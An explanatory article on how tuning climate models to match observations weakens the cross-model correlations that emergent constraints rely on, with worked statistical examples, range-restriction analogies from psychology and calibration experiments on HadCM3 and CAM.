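# How tuning models to a predictor weakens the correlations used to forecast from it

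## Emergent constraints and how climate models are tuned

An emergent constraint is a statistical method that climate scientists use to narrow a forecast. Climate models disagree about the future, and sometimes the models with a high value of some present-day quantity also predict a large future change. If researchers can measure that quantity in the real world, they can use the relation to estimate the future change. The method depends on differences between models, but model builders adjust their models to match observations, which is called tuning. If enough of them tune to the same observation, the differences between models may shrink or stop correlating with the future change. Forecasters of artificial intelligence face a version of this problem when they use benchmark scores that developers are trying to raise to predict what language models will be able to do.

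### Why climate models give different answers

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, ocean and land into a grid and calculates how air, water and energy move between cells over time. Much of the physics is old and well tested, but the cells are too large for the model to compute most clouds individually. Cells in a global model are typically 25 to 300 km across, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), and most clouds are far smaller. Developers therefore use a formula, called a parameterization, to estimate the clouds' combined effect from quantities the model does calculate, such as the cell's average temperature and humidity.

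There is usually more than one defensible way to write such a formula. Developers can derive the cloud cover of a cell from an empirical relation with humidity, or represent the clouds as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface, or as a family of plumes. Each version also contains parameters, which are numbers that somebody has to choose. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, point out that these parameters differ in how well they can be measured. Physicists know the acceleration due to gravity very well, and laboratories can measure chemical reaction rates with some error. But a parameter like the "erosion rate" of a cloud exists mainly because the formula needs one, and it corresponds to no well-defined physical process that anyone could measure.

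Modelling groups have built a few dozen models with different choices of this sort, and the choices affect the forecasts. The models are usually compared by their equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 1.5 to 6 °C across contemporary models. Most of the figures come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which the groups run the same experiments and pool the results. Its numbered phases, such as CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, each collect a generation of models. A quantity's spread is its standard deviation across the models in such a set.

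Weather forecasters deal with imperfect parameterizations by trial and error. They forecast a hurricane, compare the forecast with the storm's actual path, and keep the formulas that did well. Over many storms, the forecasts improve and converge. Williamson and colleagues note that nobody can do this for the climate of 2100, because there is only one future and the forecast has to be made before it happens. Instead, climate scientists have usually checked how well each model reproduces basic features of today's climate, such as the pattern of temperature and rainfall. In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, Hall, Cox and colleagues repeat a critical name for this practice, a "beauty contest", and object that nobody knows how much a model's accuracy about the present climate has to do with a correct response to greenhouse gases.

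### Reading a forecast off a line

An emergent constraint replaces the general likeness with one well-chosen quantity. This is the predictor, X, which each model simulates and which people can also measure now. The quantity that researchers want to forecast is the response, Y. They look for a relation across the models of the form

Y = f(X) + ε

where f is a function that the models share and ε is a comparatively small leftover that differs from one model to the next.

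The researcher takes the same experiment from every model and plots each model as a point, with X on the horizontal axis and Y on the vertical. If the points lie close to a line, she fits the line and uses it to read off the Y value that corresponds to the observed X. Because the observation has an error, she uses a range of X values, which gives a range of Y values, and she widens that range to allow for the scatter of the points around the line. The constraint is useful if the resulting range is narrower than the models' original range. Researchers call the relation f "emergent" because it appears only when the whole set of models is plotted, since a single model gives only one point.

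A little algebra shows what the narrowing depends on. Let σ(X) and σ(Y) be the spreads of the predictor and the response, r their correlation across the models, and u the standard error of the observation. The least-squares line has slope r·σ(Y)/σ(X), so the observation's error adds an error of r·σ(Y)·u/σ(X) to the forecast. Scatter around the line adds σ(Y)·√(1 − r²). Adding the squares of the two and dividing by the original variance, σ(Y)², gives

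remaining share of the variance = 1 − r²·(1 − u²/σ(X)²)

If r² is 0.92 and the observation is perfect, the standard deviation of the forecast falls to about 28 percent of the models' spread in Y. If the observation's error is half the spread in X, the standard deviation falls only to 56 percent. If the error equals the spread in X, the forecast does not narrow, however good the correlation. This simple calculation omits the uncertainty in the line, which can be considerable when there are few models, and assumes that the real world lies near the line as another model would.

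### Snow albedo feedback

The value 0.92 comes from the earliest well-documented case, which concerns the snow albedo feedback. Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects, and it is much higher for snow than for bare ground. When warming melts the snow, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and the region warms further. This feedback matters a good deal for the populated northern continents. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, found that its strength differed by a factor of three across 17 models.

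Hall and Qu first worked out where the difference between models came from. The extra sunlight absorbed per degree of warming is the product of the incoming sunlight, the change in the planet's albedo as seen from space per unit change in surface albedo, and the surface albedo lost per degree. Most models agreed to within 10 percent on the second factor, with the albedo seen from space changing about half as much as the surface albedo. Nearly all of the disagreement was in the surface albedo lost per degree, and Hall and Qu used this ratio, under future climate change, as their response. They calculated it for April, over land north of 30°N, from the difference between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries in each simulation.

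For the predictor, Hall and Qu used the same ratio, calculated from the seasonal cycle. The northern continents warm and lose snow between April and May every year, so the predictor is the drop in albedo between the two months divided by the rise in temperature. Across the models, the seasonal and century-scale ratios were related with r² = 0.92 and a slope of nearly one. A model that lost a lot of albedo per degree in spring lost about as much per degree over two centuries. Hall and Qu also gave a physical reason, which is that snow responds to warmth so quickly that its retreat in a single spring closely resembles its retreat under long-term warming.

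Hall and Qu then compared the models with an observed value, calculated from nearly 20 years of satellite measurements of albedo and a standard reconstruction of past temperatures. Three models came very close to the observed range. In eleven the feedback was clearly too weak, and in three it was too strong, though by no more than 20 percent. Since the slope is close to one, most of the models probably underestimated the future feedback too. The satellite record is the weakest part of the comparison, because the instruments measured reflection in one visible channel and an assumed relation was used to convert it to albedo over the whole solar spectrum. Hall and Qu accepted that the true uncertainty was somewhat larger than their error bar. But for the models with the weakest feedback to be right, the satellite figure for the April-to-May drop in albedo would have to be too large by a factor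 of two.

They wanted modellers to use this result to correct the seasonal ratio in their models, and they expected the forecasts to converge once that had happened. They had a candidate for the cause, since in their preliminary results the strength of the feedback varied with the albedo that each model prescribed for deep snow. That fits with a later decomposition of the simulated feedback, reported in *Using models and satellite observations* (Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), which attributed 80 percent of the total to the contrast between snow-covered and snow-free land. If a model's snow albedo is wrong, both its spring value and its future value are wrong, and correcting the albedo should improve both. Such convergence would clearly be progress, even though it would leave the next researcher with a weaker correlation across models.

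### What a constraint needs

Williamson and colleagues list the conditions for a usable constraint. The main one, which already appears in the algebra above, is that the models must differ in X by much more than the uncertainty in the real measurement. The value of X within each model should also be well determined, and the real value should fall inside the range of the models so that the line doesn't have to be extrapolated. Similar requirements apply to Y.

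The models must also share the relation. If f is one function in half of the models and another in the rest, a line through all the points fits neither group. The real climate must share the relation too, which work on models cannot fully establish. Hall and colleagues point out that if every model leaves out the same process, or represents it with the same unrealistic formula, the constraint cannot reveal the mistake. Williamson and colleagues describe a related case involving rain that evaporates from leaves before it reaches the soil. Many models have too little of this evaporation. If developers have compensated with too much evaporation through the plants themselves, the total may look right, but a researcher who uses evaporation through plants as the predictor and enters its true value will get a biased forecast.

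Some correlations also arise by chance, because CMIP sets contain only roughly 10 to 40 models, each with a very large number of output variables. To show this, Williamson and colleagues replaced the climate models with random number generators, each producing 100 unrelated variables. Some of the 4,950 possible pairs were strongly correlated, and smaller sets produced more of them. For this reason, Hall and colleagues treat a correlation alone as only a "proposed" constraint. They also look for a plausible mechanism, evidence that the mechanism operates in the models, and the same relation in a new set of models. They add that probably no constraint is ever completely confirmed, and that a new set is never a fully independent test because successive generations of models share so much with their predecessors.

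Clouds are often the physical connection between a predictor and ECS. Williamson and colleagues describe 2018 work by Caldwell and co-workers on several predictors that look unrelated, including the mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere, the height of tropical low clouds and the variability of global temperature. All of them correlated with the shortwave cloud feedback, which is the change in the sunlight that clouds reflect as the world warms. The CMIP5 models differed so much in this feedback that it strongly affected their differences in ECS, so almost any predictor that correlates with the feedback will also correlate with ECS. Such predictors are useful because the process behind them varies widely between models.

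Williamson and colleagues call it "almost a paradox" that emergent constraints, which are meant to reduce disagreement between models, work well only when the models disagree widely. If modellers knew every equation and could solve it exactly, all the models would produce the same correct forecast, and the plot would shrink to a single point. The worry is that models may instead converge because modelling groups steer new ones towards the published range of a constraint, intentionally or not, since few groups want to be the outlier. Williamson and colleagues imagine a group that adds the nitrogen cycle to its model, which limits plant growth and so lowers the future uptake of carbon by land. To stay in line with an older estimate, the group might then exaggerate the fertilizing effect of carbon dioxide on plants. The forecast would stay the same but contain two errors. At the time of writing,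 Williamson and colleagues had not encountered an excessive loss of spread of this kind.

In that scenario, people aim at the forecast. Modellers can also narrow the spread in the predictor without knowing of any constraint, by matching their models to observations, which they do routinely.

### How modellers tune

Hourdin and colleagues define tuning as choosing parameter values that reduce some measure of the mismatch between a model's output and selected observations to a minimum, or at least to an acceptable level. Other fields call this calibration. Some climate modellers dislike that word because they know the adjusted values also make up for faults elsewhere in the model, often unknown ones.

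Modelling groups tune their own models in several stages. They may first calibrate a new parameterization alone, in a version of the model with a single column of air. Next they adjust the whole atmosphere with sea surface temperatures held at observed values, and they treat the ocean and land similarly. Finally they couple the components and adjust the full system. Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 poll of 23 modelling centres, in which 22 said they adjusted parameters to obtain properties such as a balanced radiation budget. Of the centres, 83 percent did so in runs of the atmosphere and land alone and 74 percent in coupled runs under 1850 conditions.

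Modellers tune the radiation budget first because a model without a balanced budget cannot be used for experiments. If a simulated planet absorbs more energy than it emits, it warms until the two match, and Schmidt and colleagues explain that a coupled model which starts out of balance will drift for this reason alone. The sun supplies about 340 watts per square metre, and Hourdin and colleagues estimate that an error of just 1 watt in the balance shifts the global mean temperature of a coupled model by about 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and observations leave that figure uncertain by several watts. A modeller can therefore correct an imbalance of 1 watt by changing the net effect of clouds by 5 percent, well within what the observations allow.

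Most of the adjustment is to clouds. One common parameter scales the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, there is less ice cloud, and the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Another is the critical relative humidity, a threshold for cloud formation in a grid cell. *GISS‐E2.1: Configurations and Climatology*, which documents a NASA model, reports that the developers raised one such threshold from 0.54 in the previous version to 0.655 to balance the radiation budget for 1850. Tuning can be slow. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* describes a recent manual tuning of the atmosphere model ICON in which the researchers varied 13 parameters and drew on about 300 simulations.

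In the 2014 poll, 65 percent of centres frequently adjusted cloud microphysics (the formation and fall of droplets and ice), and 52 percent frequently adjusted convection. Among parameters unrelated to clouds, the most common choice was snow albedo, which 79 percent adjusted occasionally. Snow albedo is closely related to the property that Hall and Qu suspected of causing the differences between their 17 models. The poll gives no evidence that anyone adjusted it to match the April-to-May ratio, but the example shows that a published predictor can be closely related to an ordinary tuning parameter.

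Seventy percent of the centres rated net radiation at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive tuning target, and 26 percent said the same of global mean surface temperature. They agreed less about other targets. Just over half thought it acceptable to tune the effect of clouds on radiation separately for different cloud regimes, and larger majorities accepted atmospheric circulation and sea ice as targets. Developers tend to consider rainfall when they compare whole formulas. Schmidt and colleagues report that developers at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government centre, tried alternative treatments of convection and found that the options had opposite effects on the realism of average rainfall and of tropical waves. Modellers disagree sharply about whether twentieth-century warming is a fair target.

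Researchers who fit a line through a CMIP ensemble would benefit from knowing which models were tuned to the predictor. This was hard to find out for CMIP5 because modelling groups were not required to document their tuning strategy. Schmidt and colleagues point out that if developers tuned only some of the models to a measure, weighting models by their score on that measure will favour the tuned ones, whether or not their physics is better. Hourdin and colleagues worry more broadly that the whole community might settle on one combination of targets and tune hard towards it. The models would then agree more closely, which "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it".

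### Varying the parameters on purpose

Because the parameters are uncertain, researchers can also vary them deliberately to see how the forecast changes. A perturbed parameter ensemble consists of many versions of one climate model that differ only in their parameter values. A CMIP set, by contrast, contains models that different groups built with different equations, each roughly its group's best attempt to simulate the Earth's climate.

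Williamson and colleagues trust constraints from sets of different models more than those from perturbed parameter ensembles, which are made of versions of a single model. In these ensembles the equations stay fixed and researchers usually vary only a handful of parameters, so strong correlations are easy to find and may reflect only how that one model was written. In one ensemble built from the British model HadCM3, part of the cloud feedback correlated closely with climate sensitivity. That correlation was absent from sets of different models, although those sets were smaller, which makes the comparison less clean. Varying parameters together can also upset a balance that the developers deliberately struck between opposing processes, making the individual versions less realistic. Schmidt and colleagues add that perturbed parameter ensembles cover a narrower range of results in practice.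 They are still well suited to studying tuning, because the researcher knows exactly what has changed from one version to the next.

Mauritsen and colleagues (2012), in *Tuning the climate of a global model*, compared three plausible alternative tunings of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's model. The choice of tuning affected climate sensitivity less than they had anticipated. Schmidt and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that equally valid tunings can change a model's sensitivity. Both descriptions may be fair, but three versions of one model are too few to show how large the effect is in general. Hourdin and colleagues suggest a more deliberate experiment, in which a group changes a parameter known to affect sensitivity and then retunes the rest of the model to the same targets.

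## How tuning changes a correlation across models

The effects of tuning are easiest to follow in an imaginary set of models simple enough to work out by hand. The example below uses convenient numbers, none of which comes from a climate model.

Suppose that the predictor and the response in each model are

X = p + q

Y = 0.8p + s

The term p is a process that affects both quantities, as the brightness of deep snow may do in Hall and Qu's case. The term q is anything that changes only the present-day quantity, and s is anything that changes only the future one. The three vary independently from model to model, with spreads of 1 for p, 0.5 for q and 0.4 for s. Each averages zero, and the observed value of X is also zero, so a model's X is its difference from the observation.

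The variances of independent terms add, so the variance of X is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and its spread is 1.12. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 and its spread is 0.89. Only p contributes to the covariance of X and Y, which is 0.8. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two spreads gives a correlation of 0.80, and dividing it by the variance of X gives a slope of 0.64. The slope is below 0.8 because the share of a model's error that comes from p cannot be determined from X. That share is four fifths on average, so the slope is four fifths of 0.8.

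This would be a respectable emergent constraint. Scatter around the regression line has a standard deviation of 0.89 × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.54, so a perfect observation of X could reduce the standard deviation of the forecast of Y from 0.89 to 0.54.

### Discarding models

A researcher can make a set of models agree with an observation by discarding the models that don't. Suppose the researcher discards the models farthest from zero until the spread of X is a fifth of its old value, or 0.22. If X follows a bell curve, about 27 percent of the models remain, so a set of 30 would shrink to eight.

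The surviving models have not changed, so they still lie around the same line with the same scatter, and the slope stays at 0.64. The variance of Y is now the scatter, 0.288, plus the small part from differences in X, which is 0.64² × 0.05 = 0.020. This makes the spread of Y 0.56. The correlation has fallen to 0.26, even though the relation between X and Y is unchanged, because the models differ less in X while everything else that affects Y varies as much as before.

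Psychologists call this range restriction. A university that wants to know how well an entrance test predicts grades has grades only for the students it admitted, and most of them did well on the test. The correlation among those students is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the ratio of the new spread in X to the old one. (In the earlier formula for the width of a constraint, u stood for the error of the observation.) With r = 0.80 and u = 0.2, the formula gives 0.16 / 0.62 = 0.26, as above. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give it in an equivalent form and credit a 1980 paper by Callender and Osburn. They trace the standard corrections for the effect to a 1949 book by Thorndike, who built on a paper that Karl Pearson published in 1903. Pearson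 was writing about natural selection and how it alters the variability and correlation of organs. Blanford (1902), in *Referee's report by William Thomas Blanford*, accepted that the question was important but found the paper more puzzling than enlightening.

Thorndike reported a real case in which the correlation fell almost as far. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, recount that a composite of the five scores correlated with training results at 0.64 in the whole group, but at only 0.18 among the 136 trainees whom the Air Corps would have accepted under its normal standards. An official who had seen only those 136 would have thought the tests nearly worthless. For the top 13 percent of a bell curve, the formula gives about 0.34,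 so selection on the composite may not account for the whole drop. With 136 people, chance could account for some of the rest.

The correlation for one of the five, a test of psychomotor skill, fell from 0.40 to −0.03. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) explains how this can happen. A student admitted with a low test score probably has some other strength that made up for it, so comparing admitted students by test score also compares them on those other strengths. Small simulated applicants whose performance depended on two independent traits, then admitted the top 23 percent under several rules. He concluded that the correlations among admitted students can depend as much on the admission rule as on any causal relation.

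The same thing happens to p and q in the example, which are independent in the full set but have a correlation of −0.89 among the selected models. A model with a large error in p can stay in the set only if an opposite error in q brings X back towards zero. Selection therefore favours models with small errors in both p and q, but also models with larger errors that cancel.

The formula assumes a straight-line relation, equal scatter all along the line, and selection on X alone, according to Gross and Fleischman in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. It does not require a bell-shaped distribution, as Carretta and Ree (2021) point out in *Correction for Range Restriction*. Selecting on a third quantity related to X usually weakens the correlation between X and Y less than selecting on X itself. For example, if all three quantities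 correlate with one another at 0.50, removing everything below average on X lowers the correlation between X and Y to 0.33, while removing everything below average on the third quantity lowers it only to 0.41. A researcher would be selecting on a third quantity if they dropped climate models with a poor radiation budget and then looked for a constraint based on a related property of clouds.

### Adjusting the models

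Tuning violates the selection condition because developers keep their models and change them. The effect on the correlation depends on what they change. In shared-process tuning, a developer matches X by changing the process that also drives Y (p in the example), while in separate-process tuning, she changes something that has no effect on Y (q in the example).

A model with p = 1, q = 0.5 and s = 0 has an X of 1.5, which is much too high, and a Y of 0.8. Under shared-process tuning, the developer lowers p to −0.5, which brings X to zero and Y to −0.4. Under separate-process tuning, she lowers q to −1 instead, which also brings X to zero but leaves Y at 0.8. The two versions match the observation equally well but make quite different forecasts.

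Now suppose every developer uses shared-process tuning and gets X to within a small error e, which has a spread of 0.2 and is independent of everything else. Then p + q = e, so each model ends up with p = e − q, and its response becomes

Y = 0.8e − 0.8q + s

The variance of Y is 0.026 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.346, so its standard deviation is 0.59. X and Y now share only e, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and their correlation is 0.27. The slope rises to 0.80 because the remaining differences in X all come from p.

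These numbers are close to those for selection, and shared-process tuning has a similar benefit. The models' projections now agree more closely, and the agreement is mostly justified. Williamson and colleagues expect this result, writing that reducing the spread in X by adjusting parameterizations ought to reduce the spread in Y if the relation comes from physics that the models share.

Even so, this tuning overcorrects a little. The developer attributes the whole mismatch in X to p, although on average a fifth of it came from q. A model that had p exactly right and q too high by 0.5 ends up with p too low by 0.5, and its forecast gets worse. If every model matched the observation perfectly, the spread of Y would be 0.57, slightly more than the 0.54 a researcher could have got by fitting a straight line to the untuned models.

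Separate-process tuning sets q = e − p in each model, so X now equals e. Because e is unrelated to Y, the correlation and the slope are both zero. All the models reproduce the observation, but the spread of their forecasts, Y, stays at 0.89 because the formula for Y doesn't contain q.

Williamson and colleagues report quite substantial anecdotal evidence that errors that cancel are common in climate models. Developers often improve one component and find that the simulation of today's climate gets worse, because the old error had been offsetting another. The simulation recovers only when they fix the second component too. In the example, separate-process tuning creates such a pair of errors in nearly every model. The observation still contains information about p. A researcher who has kept the untuned versions can fit the old line and get a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.54, but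 she can't recover that line from the tuned versions.

The correlation collapses in both cases, but only shared-process tuning narrows the forecast. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the collapse alone whether tuning to the observation has narrowed the forecast.

A developer could find out which kind of parameter she has by changing it and rerunning the model. Williamson and colleagues propose experiments like this as a test of constraints. If a parameter belongs to a part of the climate that is supposed to be unrelated to the constraint, changing it should not change Y. If it belongs to the relevant process, an extreme value should push the model towards one end of the line. Modelling centres often have only enough computing time for the standard scenarios, but dedicated experiments are needed to find out whether tuning in real models is more like the shared or the separate case.

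Most real adjustments probably combine the two. If developers in the example correct half of each mismatch through p and half through q, the correlation drops to 0.13, lower than under pure shared-process tuning, but the spread of Y is 0.61, almost as narrow as before. At least with these numbers, tuning partly through the shared process is enough to get most of the benefit.

### Partial tuning and uneven gains

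Developers also stop before the match is complete, because they have other targets and limited time. Suppose they shrink every model's distance from the observation by 80 percent, working entirely through q, and that their adjustments then leave an independent error with a spread of 0.2. The tuned predictor is

X′ = 0.2(p + q) + e

The shrinking alone would leave the correlation at 0.80, because it moves all the models towards zero in proportion, as if someone had changed the units of X. The slope would be five times as steep, at 3.2. With the added error, the variance of X′ is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so its spread is 0.30, and its covariance with Y is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The spread of Y is still 0.89, because p is unchanged. The added error therefore reduces the correlation to 0.60 and the slope to 1.78.

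Even with a correlation of 0.60, applying the old line to the tuned models produces large errors. Tuned models with X′ = 0.3 have an average response of 0.53, but the old slope of 0.64 predicts 0.19. The old slope predicts too little because the small difference that remains in X′ was much larger before tuning.

Refitting the line fixes the slope but leaves the constraint more sensitive to errors in the observation. If the observation has a standard error of 0.2, the forecast of Y from the untuned models has a standard deviation of 0.55, hardly worse than with a perfect observation. With the partly tuned models, the standard deviation is 0.80, because the steeper slope multiplies the observational error by 1.78 and the models scatter more around the line.

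In the last case, tuning spreads the models' X values further apart. Each model's X gets an extra shift that is independent of p, q and s and has the same spread as the original X, 1.12. This could happen if developers put very different amounts of effort into raising one number, as they may with benchmark scores. The variance of X doubles to 2.5, so its spread grows to 1.58. The covariance with Y stays at 0.8, so the correlation falls to 0.57 and the slope halves to 0.32.

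Statistically, this is the same as measuring X with a bad instrument. Psychologists define a test's reliability as the share of variance in its scores that reflects real differences, and Hunter and colleagues show that an unreliable predictor multiplies the correlation by the square root of its reliability. The reliability here is one half, so the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.57. Unreliability also weakens regression slopes, as Carretta and Ree note in their guide to pilot selection.

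Uneven gains from tuning are harder to detect than ordinary measurement error, which researchers can estimate by giving the test twice and comparing the scores. A gain from tuning would be there both times, so the test would look perfectly reliable. Such gains are also unlikely to average zero, since developers usually try to move the score in one direction. If the average gain were 1, forecasts of Y from the old line would be 0.64 too high on average, in addition to the extra scatter.

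| Case | Spread of X | Correlation | Slope | Spread of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Selection | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Shared-process tuning | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Separate-process tuning | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Partial tuning, through q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| Uneven gains | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

### Why the old correlation is hard to recover

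Psychologists routinely use the range-restriction formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted and the spread of X in each group. Carretta and Ree (2021) describe a test of several such corrections on the scores of 147,288 US Navy enlistees. The corrections were less accurate when selection was extreme, but the corrected values were always closer to the true correlations than the uncorrected ones.

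A researcher can safely apply the reversed formula to a set of tuned climate models only if they already know that the models were selected and not altered. In the example, the formula recovers the original correlation exactly for selection, turning 0.26 back into 0.80. For shared-process tuning it gives 0.85, which is fairly close. For partial tuning it gives 0.94, which would lead a researcher to conclude that the original constraint was far better than it was. For separate-process tuning it gives zero, and for uneven gains it gives 0.44, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.57.

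Even then she would need many more models than she is likely to have. Suppose 30 independent models are left after selection, with a true correlation of 0.26. The correlation she calculates could easily be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.57, and correcting those two values gives −0.49 and 0.96.

The same shortage of models makes it hard to tell shared-process from separate-process tuning by their correlations. If X and Y are unrelated, one in 20 sets of 30 independent models will still show a correlation stronger than about 0.36 in either direction by chance. Researchers who use the customary 5 percent threshold therefore treat anything weaker as compatible with zero. A true correlation of 0.27 would exceed the threshold only about 30 percent of the time. This is low even by the standards of psychology. Carretta and Ree's pilot selection report cites figures showing that studies in one leading journal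 had an average chance of 46 percent of detecting a real effect, and 37 percent two decades later.

A researcher would need a little over 100 models to detect a correlation of 0.27 four times out of five. CMIP sets are much smaller, and their models are not fully independent. Williamson and colleagues note that some centres submit several versions of one model and that different centres share components or write them in similar ways. If 30 models held only as much information as 15 independent ones, the threshold would rise to about 0.51.

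The fall in the correlation is much easier to see. A drop from 0.80 to 0.27 between two sets of 30 models is about three times its standard error, so researchers would usually notice that a constraint had weakened, but they couldn't tell why from the correlation.

### Telling the cases apart

Researchers can measure three other things in the old and new sets. One is the spread of X, which grows only when gains are uneven. In the other cases it shrinks, as expected when developers try to match X.

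The slope is most useful when the models still differ a fair amount in X. Partial tuning makes it nearly three times as steep, and uneven gains cut it in half. With 30 models in each set, both changes are about two and a half times their standard errors. After tight tuning, the slope is nearly useless because the models no longer differ enough in X to estimate it precisely. For shared-process tuning, its true value is 0.80, but the standard error is about 0.5.

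The remaining measurement, the spread of Y, falls by about a third under shared-process tuning and doesn't change under separate-process tuning. With 30 models before and 30 after, a standard test would detect the fall about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as a test would detect a correlation of 0.27. The evidence is still far from conclusive, because the spread can also fall if modellers aim directly at a published forecast, or grow if a new generation of models includes a process that the old one left out. The spread also doesn't distinguish shared-process tuning from selection, though a researcher can usually check whether any models are missing. But it is the only one of the three measurements that shows whether matching the observation has narrowed the forecast.

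## Whether models tuned to the same clouds and radiation agree about the future

Two teams have measured how much spread in Y remains after tuning a real climate model. Each took a single model, produced several versions that matched present-day radiation and rainfall reasonably well, and then raised the carbon dioxide to see how much each version warmed. Tett, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Does model calibration reduce uncertainty in climate projections?*, found that their versions warmed by nearly the same amount. Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023), in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, obtained versions with an ECS from 3.7 to more than 5 °C. Both teams matched a collection of observations rather than a single predictor.

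### Searching for the best fit

Tett and colleagues tuned only the atmosphere of HadCM3, a British model more than 20 years old. They ran it with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and compared the years from March 2000 to February 2005 with observations, using 21 targets. Eighteen were averages of six quantities over each of three regions, the tropics and the latitudes to the north and south. The six quantities were air temperature and rainfall over land, reflected sunlight, outgoing heat radiation, and the temperature and relative humidity of the middle atmosphere. Two more targets described the pattern of surface pressure, and the last was the planet's net absorbed radiation, which they wanted to be 0.5 watts per square metre.

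They combined the mismatches into one number, called a cost function, and had an algorithm look for the parameter values that made it smallest:

cost(p) = [(s − o)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − o) + 50·(N − 0.5)²] / 21

Here p is the list of parameter values, s and o are the simulated and observed values of the first 20 targets, and N is the net radiation. The matrix C holds the uncertainties due to observational errors and random variations in the weather. If the uncertainties in different targets were unrelated, the first term would be the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance. The second term heavily penalizes errors in the radiation budget, adding about 0.6 to the cost of a model that misses the target by 0.5 watts. Dividing by 21 gives an average, so a cost near 1 means that the model's errors are about as large as expected from the uncertainties.

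For one ensemble, Tett and colleagues varied seven parameters that affect clouds, convection and radiation, and tuned them with the Gauss-Newton algorithm. It starts from one set of parameter values, changes each parameter slightly, and reruns the model to see how every targeted quantity responds. It then assumes those responses are linear, calculates which parameter values would minimize the overall mismatch with the target values, and repeats the process from there. The team ran the algorithm ten times from deliberately extreme starting values. For the other ensemble, they varied 14 parameters, including the brightness of sea ice, and used a local search that doesn't calculate slopes. They ran that search five times.

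They then connected each of the 15 tuned atmospheres to the model's ocean and ran four experiments: 180 years with constant carbon dioxide, 140 years with carbon dioxide rising 1 percent a year, 40 years after a sudden doubling, and 40 years after a sudden quadrupling. Besides ECS, they calculated the transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The table compares their results with the CMIP sets. The numbers after ± are spreads, and the last row shows how much HadCM3 varies by chance with its parameters unchanged.

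| Set | Range of cost | ECS (°C) | TCR (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5 | 3.1–9.1 | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |
| CMIP6 | 2.8–8.2 | 3.9 ± 1 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |
| HadCM3, 7 parameters tuned | 4.4–5.3 | 3.1 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 0.05 |
| HadCM3, 14 parameters tuned | 3.1–3.7 | 3.1 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.1 |
| HadCM3, chance variation only | – | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.03 |

Tett and colleagues report that the uncertainty in ECS and TCR is two to six times smaller than in the CMIP sets. ECS varied hardly more among the seven-parameter versions than it does among repeated runs of one version. The parameter values of these versions still differed a good deal, so the observations had tightly constrained the response but not the parameters.

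This was possible because two effects of clouds offset each other. If cloud cover shrinks as the world warms, the planet reflects less sunlight, which adds to the warming, but it also loses more heat to space, which reduces the warming. The tuned versions differed considerably in each feedback, but a version with a large value of one had a large opposing value of the other, so the totals were nearly equal.

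A comparison with CMIP alone cannot show that tuning produced the agreement, since versions of one model might agree anyway. Tett and colleagues got better evidence by measuring how each parameter affects the targets and the warming. They used those sensitivities to convert uncertainty in the observations into uncertainty in the warming, and the result was similar to the spreads in their ensembles. When they made the observational errors a hundred times larger, effectively removing the observations, the uncertainty in the warming became much larger. Observations of rainfall over land, reflected sunlight and net radiation provided most of the constraint.

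Sea ice was the main exception. When the team set the parameter for its brightness to the maximum and left everything else at standard values, the cost function rose only from 4.6 to 4.8, but ECS rose from 3.0 to 3.5 °C. In the worked example, this parameter would belong to s, which affects the future without affecting X. A different target could have constrained it, because the same change cooled the coupled model's pre-industrial climate by about 1 °C. This cooling could not appear in the tuning runs because they used observed sea ice.

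An older experiment with an American model, the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM), gave a similar result. Jackson, Sen and colleagues (2008), in *Error Reduction and Convergence in Climate Prediction*, imitated six modelling groups that start with the same model and targets but tune independently. They ran six random searches over six cloud and convection parameters, with an 11-year simulation at every step, and kept the best version from each search after about 41 steps. The model's default sensitivity was 2.4 °C, and the six tuned versions clustered around 3 °C, although they differed in how individual regions responded. The team reported a mistake that weakens this evidence. They forgot to weight the radiation budget by area, which left the tuned versions 4 to 7 watts per square metre out of balance. Few modelling groups would accept an imbalance that large.

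### Keeping every version that fits

Hourdin and colleagues object to the idea of a best fit. They argue that an optimizer automatically overtunes, meaning that it forces the closest possible agreement with the chosen targets even if this creates errors in the projections or in parts of the climate that nobody was checking. Adding or removing a single target can also make a completely different model the best fit. The overcorrection in the worked example was a mild case of overtuning.

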